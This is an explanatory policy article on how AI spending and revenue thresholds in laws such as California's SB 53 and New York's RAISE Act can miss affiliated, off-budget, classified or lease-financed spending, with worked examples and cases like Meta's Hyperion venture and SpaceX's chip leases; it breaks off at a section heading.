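# Can budget-based reporting capture off-budget, classified or affiliated spending on AI development?

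## What is budget-based reporting, and how can spending escape it?

Budget-based reporting is a way to regulate or monitor an activity using the amount of money that the companies or governments carrying it out declare. That amount may determine whether legal duties apply or whether someone has broken a limit, or it may simply inform outsiders. In AI, the relevant amount is development spending, which covers the money and resources that go into creating or improving models, including experiments, staff, data and computing, but not the cost of serving customers.

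Spending thresholds appeal to lawmakers because spending roughly indicates scale. The most advanced models cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, which few firms can afford. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers sample statutory language covering any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend more than that in the current one. Most of these terms would need definitions, especially "spent" and "entity".

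### Triggers, caps, floors and plain duties

The $1 billion in that sample is a spending trigger, an amount above which legal duties begin, not a limit on spending. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, treat thresholds for computing power as a filter that prompts further scrutiny, not as an end in themselves, and thresholds in dollars can be read the same way. Developers have an incentive to declare slightly less than the trigger, and it is strongest for those just above it. A developer that spends $1.05 billion avoids every duty by keeping 5 percent of its costs out of the declared total, while one that spends $5 billion would have to keep out four-fifths.

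A spending cap is an amount that nobody may exceed. It rewards under-reporting more strongly than a reporting requirement does, because a developer over the cap who reports honestly has to give up part of the project, not just fill in forms.

A spending floor, a minimum that someone must spend, reverses the incentive. If a law required developers to spend a tenth of their research budget on safety, they would gain by calling more of their work safety research. An exemption can have the same effect. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose letting developers exclude from the count any activity that serves only to reduce risks to society, so that a trigger does not discourage precautions. They concede that it is hard to tell such work from "safetywashing", in which developers present capability research as safety research, and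 they would require a justification that auditors can check.

A duty only to report spending sets no threshold, so whether a firm overstates or understates its spending depends on its audience. It may want a large figure to attract investors or a small one to look efficient. Publishing a figure is also not enough to make spending transparent. *Transparency in military expenditure*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), assesses whether military budget figures are readily available and how reliable, detailed and comprehensive they are, and a single unexplained total meets only the first of those tests.

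### One data centre, five amounts

Suppose a company builds an AI data centre with one gigawatt of server power. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion is for the rest, including the building, land, and electrical and cooling equipment. The schedule that follows is invented, but the totals are Epoch AI's.

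In January the board approves a budget of $44 billion, which is a plan; no money has moved. In March the company signs contracts for $30 billion of hardware, to arrive over two years. This is a future commitment, which binds the company but does not yet count as spending. According to BTW Media, Microsoft's 2026 annual filing lists $329.1 billion of such commitments in leases that had not yet begun, most of them for data centres. None of that sum is current debt or cash already paid.

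By December the company has received $15 billion of buildings and machines and paid for $12 billion of them. Its outlay is $12 billion, while its capital expenditure, the value of long-lived assets acquired in the period, is $15 billion. The two also differ in real accounts. For the quarter ending in June 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported $41 billion of capital expenditure but $35.8 billion of cash paid for property and equipment. The difference is close to the $5.6 billion it took on in finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases.

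The fifth amount is the expense, the cost that a company recognises in its profit and loss account as it uses the asset up. If the hardware lasts five years and everything else lasts 15, the finished data centre adds about $6.9 billion a year in expense, before electricity and staff. (The true figure is a little lower because land does not wear out.) In the first year of construction, this expense is zero because the centre is not yet in use. If a reporting rule measures expense, a developer halfway through a $44 billion project could therefore truthfully report that the project has cost it almost nothing so far.

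Lifespans are also a matter of judgement. In a separate model of a one-gigawatt data centre, which includes running costs and the cost of capital, Epoch AI estimates a yearly cost of about $8.5 billion. Changing only the assumed lifespan of the hardware raises the estimate to about $13 billion for three years, or lowers it to $7 billion for seven.

Changing the assumed lifespan of assets can even change reported capital expenditure. In July 2026 Microsoft announced that it would assume its data centres and offices last 25 years instead of 15. A 15-year lease would then cover only three-fifths of a building's assumed life instead of all of it, so more of the company's future leases will count as operating leases, which are treated like rent, and fewer as finance leases, which are treated like purchases. Microsoft includes finance leases in capital expenditure and excludes operating leases.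 Its forecast for calendar 2026 therefore fell from $190 billion, the figure given by CFO Dive, to about $175 billion, with investment plans otherwise unchanged. That drop of about $15 billion is fifteen times the sample trigger.

Governments account for spending differently from companies. The White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026), a chapter of the US budget documents, describes three stages: Congress grants budget authority, which is permission to commit money; agencies incur obligations, such as signed contracts; and paying those obligations produces outlays. Of the $8,346 billion of new authority proposed for fiscal 2027, 22 percent would lead to outlays only in later years. The federal budget also records capital investment when the cash is paid, rather than spreading it over the asset's life. A ministry that built the data centre described above would show $12 billion in the first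 year, where the company shows no expense. Anyone who adds or compares the two figures has to convert one to the other's accounting basis first.

### The gap as a sum

Even with one agreed meaning of "spent", the declared figure can fall short of the true one in several ways. As a sum:

*actual spending = declared spending + off-budget spending + classified spending + affiliated spending + in-kind contributions + misclassified spending − anything counted twice*

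| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Off-budget | Public spending outside the regular published budget, for instance through special funds, state companies or loans | A state power company builds a computing centre for a national laboratory out of its own revenue. |
| Classified | Public spending whose amount or purpose is secret, though some officials or legislators may see it | An intelligence agency trains a model under a budget line that only one parliamentary committee may read. |
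| Affiliated | Spending by a body that controls the declaring body, that the declaring body controls, or that shares a controlling owner with it | A laboratory's sister company buys the chips on which the laboratory trains its models. |
| In-kind | A resource supplied without a matching cash payment | A cloud provider gives a laboratory a year of free computing. |
| Misclassified | AI development spending under some other heading | A firm books the wages of its training engineers as customer support. |
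| Counted twice | The same money in two declarations | A laboratory pays its sister company $50 million for computing, the sister spends it on electricity, and both declare $50 million. |

The sum is correct only if each dollar is counted in just one term. If an intelligence agency buys chips through a state company, the purchase is both classified and off-budget, and an investigator who enters it under both headings counts it twice. Under a spending floor, the misclassified term can be negative, because the declaring body has included costs that do not belong.

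"Off-budget" is the term most likely to mislead, because it has a narrower legal meaning in the United States. It refers there to Social Security and the Postal Service, which Congress has excluded from the budget totals by law. The White House still publishes their outlays, $1,432 billion in fiscal 2025, beside the on-budget figure and adds the two together. *Managing and Controlling Extrabudgetary Funds*, a 2006 IMF paper, found that the equivalent funds in other countries account on average for 40 to 45 percent of central government expenditure, and that two-thirds of this is social security. Off-budget spending alone is therefore poor evidence of a secret programme.

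Loans are less visible because the US budget shows a loan's expected cost to the government in present value, not the sum lent. If an agency lent $10 billion to a data-centre builder and expected to lose 5 percent of it, $500 million would appear as outlays, and the remaining $9.5 billion would pass through a financing account outside the budget.

Companies can get a similar effect from a special purpose vehicle, a legally separate entity set up to own particular assets and borrow against them. If the vehicle owns a data centre and rents it to the developer, most of the related debt may appear in the vehicle's accounts, which is known as off-balance-sheet financing. The vehicle's costs count as affiliated spending if the developer controls it. If outside investors control it, it is not an affiliate, and the developer's accounts may show little more than the rent.

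### An invented case: three entities and a $1 billion trigger

Imagine a group called Aldine. In one year, Aldine Research spends $500 million on staff and experiments, Aldine Compute spends $400 million on chips and electricity, and Aldine Data spends $300 million on training data, all for one model. The law imposes duties on any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year. A cloud provider with no ownership tie to Aldine then donates $300 million worth of computing to Aldine Research.

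| Method of counting | Amounts set against the trigger | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Each entity alone, cash only | $500 million, $400 million, $300 million | No |
| Each entity alone, donation included | $800 million, $400 million, $300 million | No |
| Whole group, cash only | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| Whole group, donation included | $1.5 billion | Yes |

If regulators count each entity separately, a group's entities can together put $1.5 billion of resources into a model without any of them having to report. The amount that can go unreported grows with the number of entities, because each can spend almost $1 billion before reaching the threshold. A group with ten entities could spend nearly $10 billion.

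Group-wide counting solves that problem but can count the same money twice. Suppose Aldine Research pays Aldine Compute $400 million for machine time, and Aldine Compute spends that money on chips and electricity. The group's three ledgers then show spending of $900 million, $400 million and $300 million. The total is $1.6 billion, although only $1.2 billion has left the group. Accountants correct this through consolidation, combining the entities' accounts as if they were one and removing the payments between them. Federal budget officials do much the same when one agency rents offices from another.

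The donation did not change the outcome for the whole group, but it could for a smaller one. If a group had $800 million of cash spending and 100 million donated chip-hours, valuing those hours at $3 each would bring the total to $1.1 billion, and the law would apply. At $2 each, the total would be exactly $1 billion, and the law would not apply because it requires "more than $1 billion". Casper and colleagues would allow reasonable estimates based on the market value of computing, provided that developers document them. That seems unavoidable, but for groups near the threshold, the choice of price list determines whether the law applies.

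### Lawful, ambiguous and deliberate omissions

Aldine's $1.2 billion could have gone undeclared for different reasons. Perhaps it was a lawful omission: the three companies are years older than the law, the law applies to an "entity", and each company filed an accurate return. Most classified spending is also a lawful omission, because a statute usually permits the secrecy. So are the US loans that appear only at their expected cost. An auditor would find nothing wrong, so only a change in the definition can get the money reported.

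In other cases, nobody may be able to say with confidence what the right figure is. Aldine Data might be a joint venture that also sells to other customers, or Aldine Research might do basic research that feeds five models, only one of which is regulated. Casper and colleagues accept that grey areas like the second example will remain. Government statisticians face a similar problem. The IMF's *Further defining and subclassifying extrabudgetary units*, a 2026 proposal for its statistics manual, distinguishes separate bodies with their own budgets from "off-budget" accounts inside a ministry, but warns that the line between budgetary and extrabudgetary units is not always clear cut. The useful remedies for ambiguous items are guidance and detail. Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report in which the developer describes each activity, explains any exemption or estimate, and shows the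 calculation, so that a regulator who disputes the figure can see where the disagreement lies.

Or Aldine's managers read the bill, split the company into three, and signed returns that denied any connection. Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate such "accounting shenanigans" and answer that courts and regulators already have tools against them, including the common-control tests of banking regulation and veil piercing, in which a court disregards the separation between a company and its owners. They add that so few firms work at the frontier of AI that bad-faith evasion would be particularly obvious. This is persuasive for a well-known laboratory that suddenly acquires two affiliates, but less so for a project nobody knows about or a government that conceals its own spending, because a regulator can apply the legal tests only to entities it has already found. Requiring an itemised report doesn't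 help either if the spending is left out of it. Deliberate concealment calls for penalties and for evidence from sources other than the declaring body, such as suppliers' invoices, bank records or staff testimony.

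## Which AI rules depend on declared money, and do they count affiliates?

The main US laws on advanced AI depend on a developer's declared revenue, not its spending. California and New York both reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of affiliates. Lawmakers in both states had earlier tried to use the cost of training a model, without lasting success. The EU's AI Act relies on computing power instead. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) puts the Act's threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the two state laws.

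| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Money test | Whose money counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Over $100 million of computing to train one model | The developer's computing, whoever pays for it |
| New York's RAISE Act, first version | Replaced in March 2026 | Over $100 million of computing in final training runs | The same |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Over $500 million of revenue in the previous year | The developer and its affiliates |
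| New York's RAISE Act, final version | Applies from January 1, 2027 | Over $500 million of revenue in the previous year | The developer and its affiliates |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | Proposal | Over $1 billion a year of research and development | One "individual or entity" |

### Revenue tests in California and New York

SB 53 sets one threshold for computing power and another for revenue, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue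 in the previous calendar year, it is also a "large frontier developer". It must then publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

An affiliate is "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person". The control can be direct or indirect, "through one or more intermediaries", so control through a chain of holding companies counts. The three Aldine companies from the earlier example are therefore affiliates of one another if one owner controls all three, and nobody has to prove that their managers split the business to avoid the law.

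SB 53 does not define "control". Its wording closely follows a US securities rule that does, as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, a contract or some other means. A court might well borrow that definition. A parent with 80 percent of the votes would clearly have control under it, but the status of an investor with 30 percent and a veto over the budget could still be disputed.

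SB 53 counts affiliates towards revenue but not towards computing power. Suppose Aldine Research trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and Aldine Compute fine-tunes it with another 7 × 10^25. The finished model has used 1.4 × 10^26 operations, which is over the limit of 10^26. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use", and each company has used less than the limit. Aldine could argue that neither company is a frontier developer, even though together they produced a frontier model. If so, the group's revenue would not matter.

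New York has partly closed that gap. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition of "affiliate" and the same two thresholds as SB 53, but it also defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". Two Aldine companies that train one model together fit that description fairly well. The definition of "person" covers only nongovernmental organisations, so a model that an intelligence agency trains for itself falls outside the law whatever it costs.

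New York will also require large frontier developers to disclose their owners. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the disclosure statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of the developer, along with anyone who held such a stake in the past five years. If the company is publicly traded, the threshold is 50 percent. A developer that files false information, or doesn't file, can be fined $1,000 a day. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has already opened its registration portal and that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026. Only large frontier developers have to file, so a developer that claims to be below $500 million because it has no affiliates doesn't have to submit the list of owners that could show otherwise.

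Both laws also leave unclear how to add up a group's revenue. They refer to the gross revenue that the developer and its affiliates "collectively" had, but include no instruction to remove sales within the group. If the Aldine companies sold $150 million of services to outsiders and Aldine Compute charged its sister companies $400 million for machine time, the group's revenue would be $150 million after consolidation and $550 million before it. If internal sales count, a group that has more of them is more likely to face the stricter duties.

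### Training costs in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, if that computing cost more than $100 million. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the developer would have had to value the computing at "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", regardless of what it had actually paid. A laboratory that got its computing free from a cloud company, or at a tenth of the usual price from a sister company, would still have had to count the full market value. No other money test in the table handles in-kind contributions as well.

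The price of computing was difficult to choose, and the bill left it to the developer's reasonable assessment. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations needs about 69 million hours on such chips, which would cost $139 million at $2 an hour and $97 million at $1.40. The cost reaches the bill's $100 million threshold at about $1.44 an hour, so a developer that included a few cheap providers in its average could have taken a model out of the bill's coverage. It would have had a second reason to use a lower price, because the largest fines were based on a similar valuation. They were up to 10 percent of the market cost of the training computing for a first violation that caused or threatened serious harm, and up to 30 percent for later ones.

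When the bill was written, the $100 million test made no practical difference, because a training run of 10^26 operations already cost more than that. The test was meant to limit the law's reach later. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that as computing became cheaper, more models would have passed 10^26 operations while costing less than $100 million, and so would have been exempt. A state agency could have changed the operations threshold by regulation, but changing the dollar figure, apart from an automatic adjustment for inflation, would have required a new statute.

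New York's legislature passed a similar test in June 2025. The first version of the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. Only "the final training run" counted, again at average cloud prices, so a laboratory that spent $400 million on experiments and abandoned runs and then $90 million on a successful run would have been exempt. The cumulative total was mostly redundant, because a single model normally had to cost more than $100 million to qualify as a frontier model. It mattered mainly for developers that used someone else's frontier model to train smaller ones, which counted as frontier models if they cost $5 million or more.

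According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed this version on December 19, 2025, and on March 27, 2026 signed an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers. The amendment replaced the cost test with the revenue test and moved the start date to January 1, 2027. Under its own terms, the first version was due to take effect 90 days after signature, so New York may have had a spending trigger in effect for about a week.

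### Why revenue is a poor substitute for spending

A hypothetical start-up, Borealis, has raised $6 billion from investors, will spend $3 billion this year on training a model, and has no customers. Money from investors is not revenue, and even if interest counts, $5 billion in the bank at 4 percent earns only $200 million a year. Borealis is therefore a frontier developer but not a large one in either state, so it has to report incidents but does not have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A retailer with $20 billion in sales would have to publish the plan if it trained a model just above 10^26 operations for $150 million, a twentieth of what Borealis will spend.

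*More on SB 53*, a critique published in the newsletter *Out of Control* while the bill was before the legislature, objects both to the firms the revenue test covers and to those it exempts. It argues that the threshold discourages some firms outside the AI industry from training their own models, since about 9,100 US companies, including banks and hospital systems, had sales above $500 million in 2024. It also argues that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer because "a lean startup trained it". The critique comes from an opponent of the whole bill who thinks the risks are small and the duties aren't worth their cost. But its objection to the test doesn't depend on that view, and people who take the risks seriously would find it harder to answer. The best defence of the exemption, which the critique acknowledges, is that compliance is expensive and applying every duty to small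 firms could protect incumbents from competition.

A change in ownership can sharply raise a laboratory's relevant revenue even if the model, its cost and the source of the computing stay the same. Suppose a laboratory has $100 million in revenue, and a cloud company with $200 billion in revenue owns 30 percent of it, having supplied $4 billion of computing in exchange for the shares. The founders hold the other 70 percent. If the cloud company's stake does not amount to control, it is not an affiliate, the relevant revenue is $100 million, and the laboratory is not a large developer. If the cloud company buys another 21 percent and gains control, the relevant revenue rises to $200.1 billion.

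One advantage of revenue over spending is that firms have less reason to understate it. They want investors to see a large figure, auditors check it, and customers hold matching invoices. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions, taking into account how well people other than the developer can verify whether they apply. A spending test would fit the risk better but would be harder for outsiders to verify.

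For now, the choice makes little difference to the best-known laboratories. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have to register in New York. Revenue tests miss developers like Borealis and the cloud company's partner, at least in their first years. Both laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year, so even a firm whose revenue rises from nothing to $3 billion within a year isn't "large" until the following January.

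### The $1 billion proposal

In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating AI companies based on how much they spend, largely because they were dissatisfied with thresholds based on a model's training compute. Their main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many much larger ones at mathematics and coding. SB 1047 would almost certainly not have applied to it, because its abilities came less from the size of the training run than from new training methods and the time it spent reasoning about each question. They argue that companies change more slowly than models, so a law aimed at the biggest spenders would need fewer updates. It would also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as poor protection of research secrets.

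Their sample wording applies the $1 billion trigger to last year's actual spending or this year's planned spending on "covered artificial intelligence research and development". The term covers work intended to produce advanced models from broad data, where the developer aims, or could be expected to aim, at general abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". They offer this wording only as an illustration, and lawmakers could choose a different amount, count only spending on computing, or combine a spending test with a threshold for operations.

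Borealis, with its $3 billion, would be covered. A plan to spend is enough to trigger the law, so the duties would begin before most of the money was spent. This matters because a developer can finish a large training run within a single year. But a plan is harder to verify than a payment. If Borealis had planned to spend $900 million and then spent $1.1 billion, the law would apply only from the following January. A regulator who suspected that the real plan had been higher would need the company's internal budgets to prove it.

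The laboratory that paid for $4 billion of computing with shares is a less certain case. An accountant would value the shares and record a cost, but the laboratory's managers might argue that they had "spent" nothing because no cash left the company. SB 1047's market-price rule would have settled the question, and a drafter could easily add a similar rule to the billion-dollar trigger. Casper, Bailey and Schreier's accounting principles are one model for such a rule.

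Unlike the two state laws, the sample wording also leaves out affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan do discuss regulating closely related groups of companies elsewhere in the paper. To the objection that a developer could split its costs among several entities, they reply that US law already has four techniques for dealing with such manoeuvres.

### Four legal tests for related companies

Veil piercing makes an owner liable for a company's debts. Courts usually require evidence that the owner ran the company as an extension of itself, such as by mixing their funds or leaving the company with too little capital, and that treating the two as separate would lead to fraud or injustice. Dividing a business into several companies is not enough. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), New York's highest court held that running a taxi business through ten companies, most with only two cabs, did not by itself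 make the owner personally liable to an injured pedestrian. Aldine's lawyers would cite that case. If each of the three companies has adequate capital, its own accounts and its own board, a court probably would not pierce the veil.

Veil piercing also addresses a different problem. It determines who pays once somebody has broken the law or run up a debt. In the Aldine case, no company has reached the threshold, so there is no liability to assign. SB 1047 had the same limitation. It would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities where affiliated companies had structured themselves to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and the structure would block the recovery of penalties or damages. That was tougher than the ordinary doctrine, but it dealt with liability for violations and did not extend the bill to any more developers.

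Substantive consolidation is a bankruptcy remedy in which a court pools the assets and debts of related companies, cancels what they owe one another, and pays creditors from the pool. This is quite close to how an accountant consolidates a group's accounts, but courts treat it as a last resort. In *Owens Corning* (2005), a federal appeals court limited it to cases where the companies had ignored their separateness so thoroughly that creditors dealt with them as one, or where their affairs had become so tangled that separating them would hurt every creditor. A solvent group with orderly accounts meets neither condition, and a group trying to avoid a spending trigger would presumably keep its accounts in order.

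The integrated enterprise test from employment law is a better fit, because courts use it to decide whether a law applies. The main federal ban on employment discrimination covers employers with 15 or more employees. If one owner runs three shops with eight workers each, a court can treat them as a single employer with 24. Courts consider how far the companies' operations are connected, whether they share managers, whether one office controls labour relations, and whether they have common ownership or financial control. The test would suit Aldine well if "research spending" replaced "employees" and "research decisions" replaced "labour relations", since the three companies work on one model for one owner. But a legislature would have to write that version, because the existing test determines who the employer is.

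Banking law has the most exact definition of control. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a company controls a bank if it holds at least 25 percent of any class of voting shares, controls the election of most of the directors, or is found by the Federal Reserve to exercise a controlling influence over the bank's management or policies. Under a 2020 rule, the Federal Reserve presumes control at smaller stakes when the investor has other ties to the company, such as board seats or a large amount of business with it.

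Under the banking test, the cloud company that owns 30 percent of the laboratory controls it, provided the shares carry votes. Even with 15 percent of the votes, the cloud company would probably be presumed to have control, because it supplies most of what the laboratory buys. The integrated enterprise test might also cover the cloud company if the two companies shared managers and ran their research as one operation, although their weak common ownership would count against that finding. Veil piercing and substantive consolidation would almost certainly not cover it. The usefulness of Ball and Ramakrishnan's reply therefore depends heavily on which test lawmakers adopt. The banking test is the strongest for minority stakes, but it relies on fixed percentages that investors can plan around, as bank investors have long done by buying 24.9 percent.

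None of the four normally covers an independent contractor. The fee a developer pays a contractor still counts as the developer's own spending, so if Borealis pays an outside firm $300 million to produce training data, Borealis's total includes that $300 million. But the developer's total leaves out any of its own money that the contractor spends. Suppose an independent firm spends $700 million of its own money developing a model and hands it to a client for $50 million now and a share of future profits. Even if the client puts another $900 million into the same model, neither company's spending reaches $1 billion.

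New York's phrase "acting in concert" could help here because it requires cooperation, not control. A lawyer for the state could argue that the client and the contractor together are one "person", and therefore one frontier developer, so their combined revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold. Nobody has tested that argument, and the law is not yet in force. If the argument succeeded, it would cover more relationships than any of the four doctrines, perhaps too many, because ordinary suppliers also cooperate with their customers.

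### Caps and compulsory shares

None of the laws and bills above limits how much a developer may spend on AI. The main draft treaties for restraining advanced AI limit compute instead, which raises its own verification problems. One reason to prefer a compute limit is that a dollar cap allows more computing as prices fall. If the price of computing halves every two years, a laboratory that never exceeds a $1 billion cap can buy four times as much computing in the fifth year as in the first.

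A better-known idea is to prescribe how developers divide their budgets. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. This request needs no accounting rules, but a law requiring it would set a spending floor that depends on two declared figures instead of one: the amount spent on safety and ethical use, and the total AI research budget.

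Suppose Borealis has a research budget of $3 billion, spends $600 million of it on safety, and must spend a third of the budget, or $1 billion, on safety to comply. It could relabel $400 million of its other work as safety research. If it instead left other work out of the declared total, it would have to hide $1.2 billion, because each hidden dollar lowers the requirement by only a third of a dollar. Relabelling is also much safer for the company, because it may require only a generous reading of the word "safety", while hiding $1.2 billion means falsifying accounts. For example, training a model on human feedback makes it less likely to give dangerous answers and also makes it a better product, so a company could assign the whole cost to safety and defend the decision in good faith.

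A floor also depends on how the rule treats affiliates, though companies would evade it differently. If each company in a group had to meet the one-third share separately, every research subsidiary would need its own safety budget. If the rule applied only to the company that releases the model, Borealis could keep its safety team there and move $1.2 billion of computing and experiments to a sister company. The releasing company would then spend $600 million of its $1.8 billion budget, exactly a third, on real safety research, and every figure in its declaration would be correct.

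## What do AI companies' accounts and declared training costs leave out?

Listed companies' accounts eventually include nearly all their spending, but the cost of a data centre may not appear until years after construction begins, and then only as rent. The training costs developers publish for individual models leave out far more, usually including the experiments and abandoned versions that preceded the finished model. Most unlisted developers publish no accounts, so outsiders have to piece together their spending from suppliers' filings and press reports.

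### How a special purpose vehicle pays for a data centre

Suppose a technology company wants a $10 billion data centre without borrowing the money itself. It sets up a special purpose vehicle with an investment firm, which puts in $800 million for 80 percent of the shares, while the company puts in $200 million for the other 20 percent. The vehicle borrows the remaining $9 billion from insurers and private credit funds, which lend to businesses directly. It pays for and owns the data centre, leases it to the company, and uses the rent to repay its lenders. Because few other tenants could use such a building, the lenders usually also want the company to guarantee that it will cover some of the loss if it moves out and the building has lost value.

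In *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes this structure as common. Economically, it replaces a large upfront purchase with years of operating expenses.

The change in timing wouldn't exempt the largest companies, which spend far more than any trigger lawmakers have proposed, but it could exempt a smaller developer. Suppose a developer needs $3 billion of chips under a law with a $1 billion trigger. If it buys the chips, it passes the trigger immediately. If a vehicle buys them and rents them to the developer for five years at $750 million a year, the developer pays $3.75 billion in total but stays under the trigger every year, provided it spends no more than $250 million a year on everything else. If the arrangement counted as a finance lease, a rule based on capital expenditure would still catch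 the developer, but one based on cash payments would not.

Whether the company must consolidate a vehicle like this depends on a test in US accounting rules for "variable interest entities", which are, roughly, entities with so little equity, or with shareholders who have so little say, that share ownership does not show who is in control. A company must consolidate such an entity if the company has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance, and also must absorb losses, or may receive gains, that could be significant to the entity. A tenant that has guaranteed billions of dollars of a building's value will usually meet the condition about gains and losses. To keep the debt out of its accounts, it therefore has to show that someone else has the power to direct those activities, and the result can depend on which activities its accountants consider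 most important.

### Meta's Hyperion project

Meta is building a data-centre campus called Hyperion in Louisiana through a joint venture. Fortune (2025) reports that the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owns 80 percent of it and Meta 20 percent. A vehicle named Beignet Investor, rather than Meta, borrowed the money for the project by issuing bonds. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them, and Meta's announcement of the deal names the bond manager PIMCO as another buyer. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI* (2025), the financing was more than $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity.

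The amounts below are from Meta's (2026) quarterly filing on its position at the end of March, except the bond total, which is from IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026).

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Estimated cost of developing the campus | About $27 billion |
| Bonds issued to finance it | $27.3 billion |
| Rent Meta has committed to pay under the first leases | About $12.31 billion |
| Upper limit of Meta's guarantee, which falls over time | About $28 billion |
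| Value of Meta's stake on its own balance sheet | $2.37 billion |
| The most Meta could lose | $45.99 billion |

Meta's maximum loss on the venture is the sum of its stake, its rent, its full guarantee and the money it still has to put in, which by subtraction is about $3.3 billion. The balance sheet shows only the $2.37 billion stake, a twentieth of the maximum loss. Meta discloses the rest only in the note on investments in private companies.

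The leases start in 2029 and run for four years, with options to extend them to as many as 20. A four-year lease alone would not reassure someone lending for much longer, but Meta also guarantees the buildings' value for the first 16 years of operation. This lets lenders treat Meta as if it had signed a longer lease, while the short term keeps its recorded commitment small. If Meta left a building when the guaranteed value was $10 billion and the market value was $7 billion, it could owe the venture $3 billion. Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it considers a payment improbable.

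Meta does not consolidate the venture because it concluded that it lacks the power to make the decisions that most affect the venture's performance. It identified these as decisions about "remarketing" the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties. A reasonable argument for this is that the rent is largely settled while Meta stays, so the main uncertainty is what the buildings will be worth to somebody else afterwards. The conclusion can seem strange at first because Meta manages the construction, will manage the property and has leased every building, while remarketing becomes important mainly if Meta leaves.

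Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the conclusion but listed it as a critical audit matter, which means that it required especially difficult judgement, not that EY found an error. IFR's columnist, who had criticised the accounting months earlier, calls the listing a red flag. If Meta had reached the opposite conclusion, $27.3 billion of bonds would have been added to the $58.75 billion of long-term debt it already reports, an increase of almost half.

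The amount a spending rule captured at Meta would vary widely with the accounting line it used, and no single line will show the full $27 billion development cost. Meta's share of that cost is about $5.4 billion, which it records as an investment in another business, outside both research expense and capital expenditure. Rent will average roughly $3.1 billion a year once the leases begin.

That sum pays for buildings, power, cooling and network links, but not servers. At the prices Epoch AI gives for a typical data centre, $27 billion would cover these for a little under two gigawatts of capacity, and the computing hardware would cost another $58 billion. If Meta buys that hardware itself, it will report more than two-thirds of the total cost as ordinary capital expenditure.

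More such ventures are likely. In March 2026 Meta approved a plan to transfer $1.48 billion of land and half-built data centres to an outside party and then develop them jointly with that party.

### SpaceX's leased chips

A financing vehicle can also own the hardware. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, announced on October 26, 2026 that it had agreed to lease about $40 billion of chips and related equipment from an entity managed by Apollo Global Management, as IBTimes UK reports in *SpaceX Wanted 30,000 Nvidia Racks but May Get 20,000*. A vehicle called Saturn Funding Trust raises the money from investors. Under terms that the industry calls "hell-or-high-water", SpaceX must pay for five years even if the chips break or become obsolete.

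SpaceX's deal for Nvidia chips keeps the risks off its books, as Tom's Hardware's *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* describes, but only temporarily. According to UA.News' *SpaceX raises $44B for Nvidia chips through SPV* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, a representative of the rating agency KBRA expects the special-purpose vehicle's debt to stay off SpaceX's balance sheet but says the company must recognise its own lease liabilities when the leases begin. TechRadar's *SpaceX secures $44 billion funding deal* puts the deliveries between January and June 2027. Because this is a finance lease, SpaceX's 2026 accounts may show almost nothing for these chips, and its 2027 accounts may show most of their value at once.

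SpaceX has said the equipment will serve both Grok and its cloud customers, but it has not given the split. Even after the full amount appears on the balance sheet, nobody outside the company will know how much of it is AI development spending.

### "Shadow borrowing" and Nikkei's $1.65 trillion

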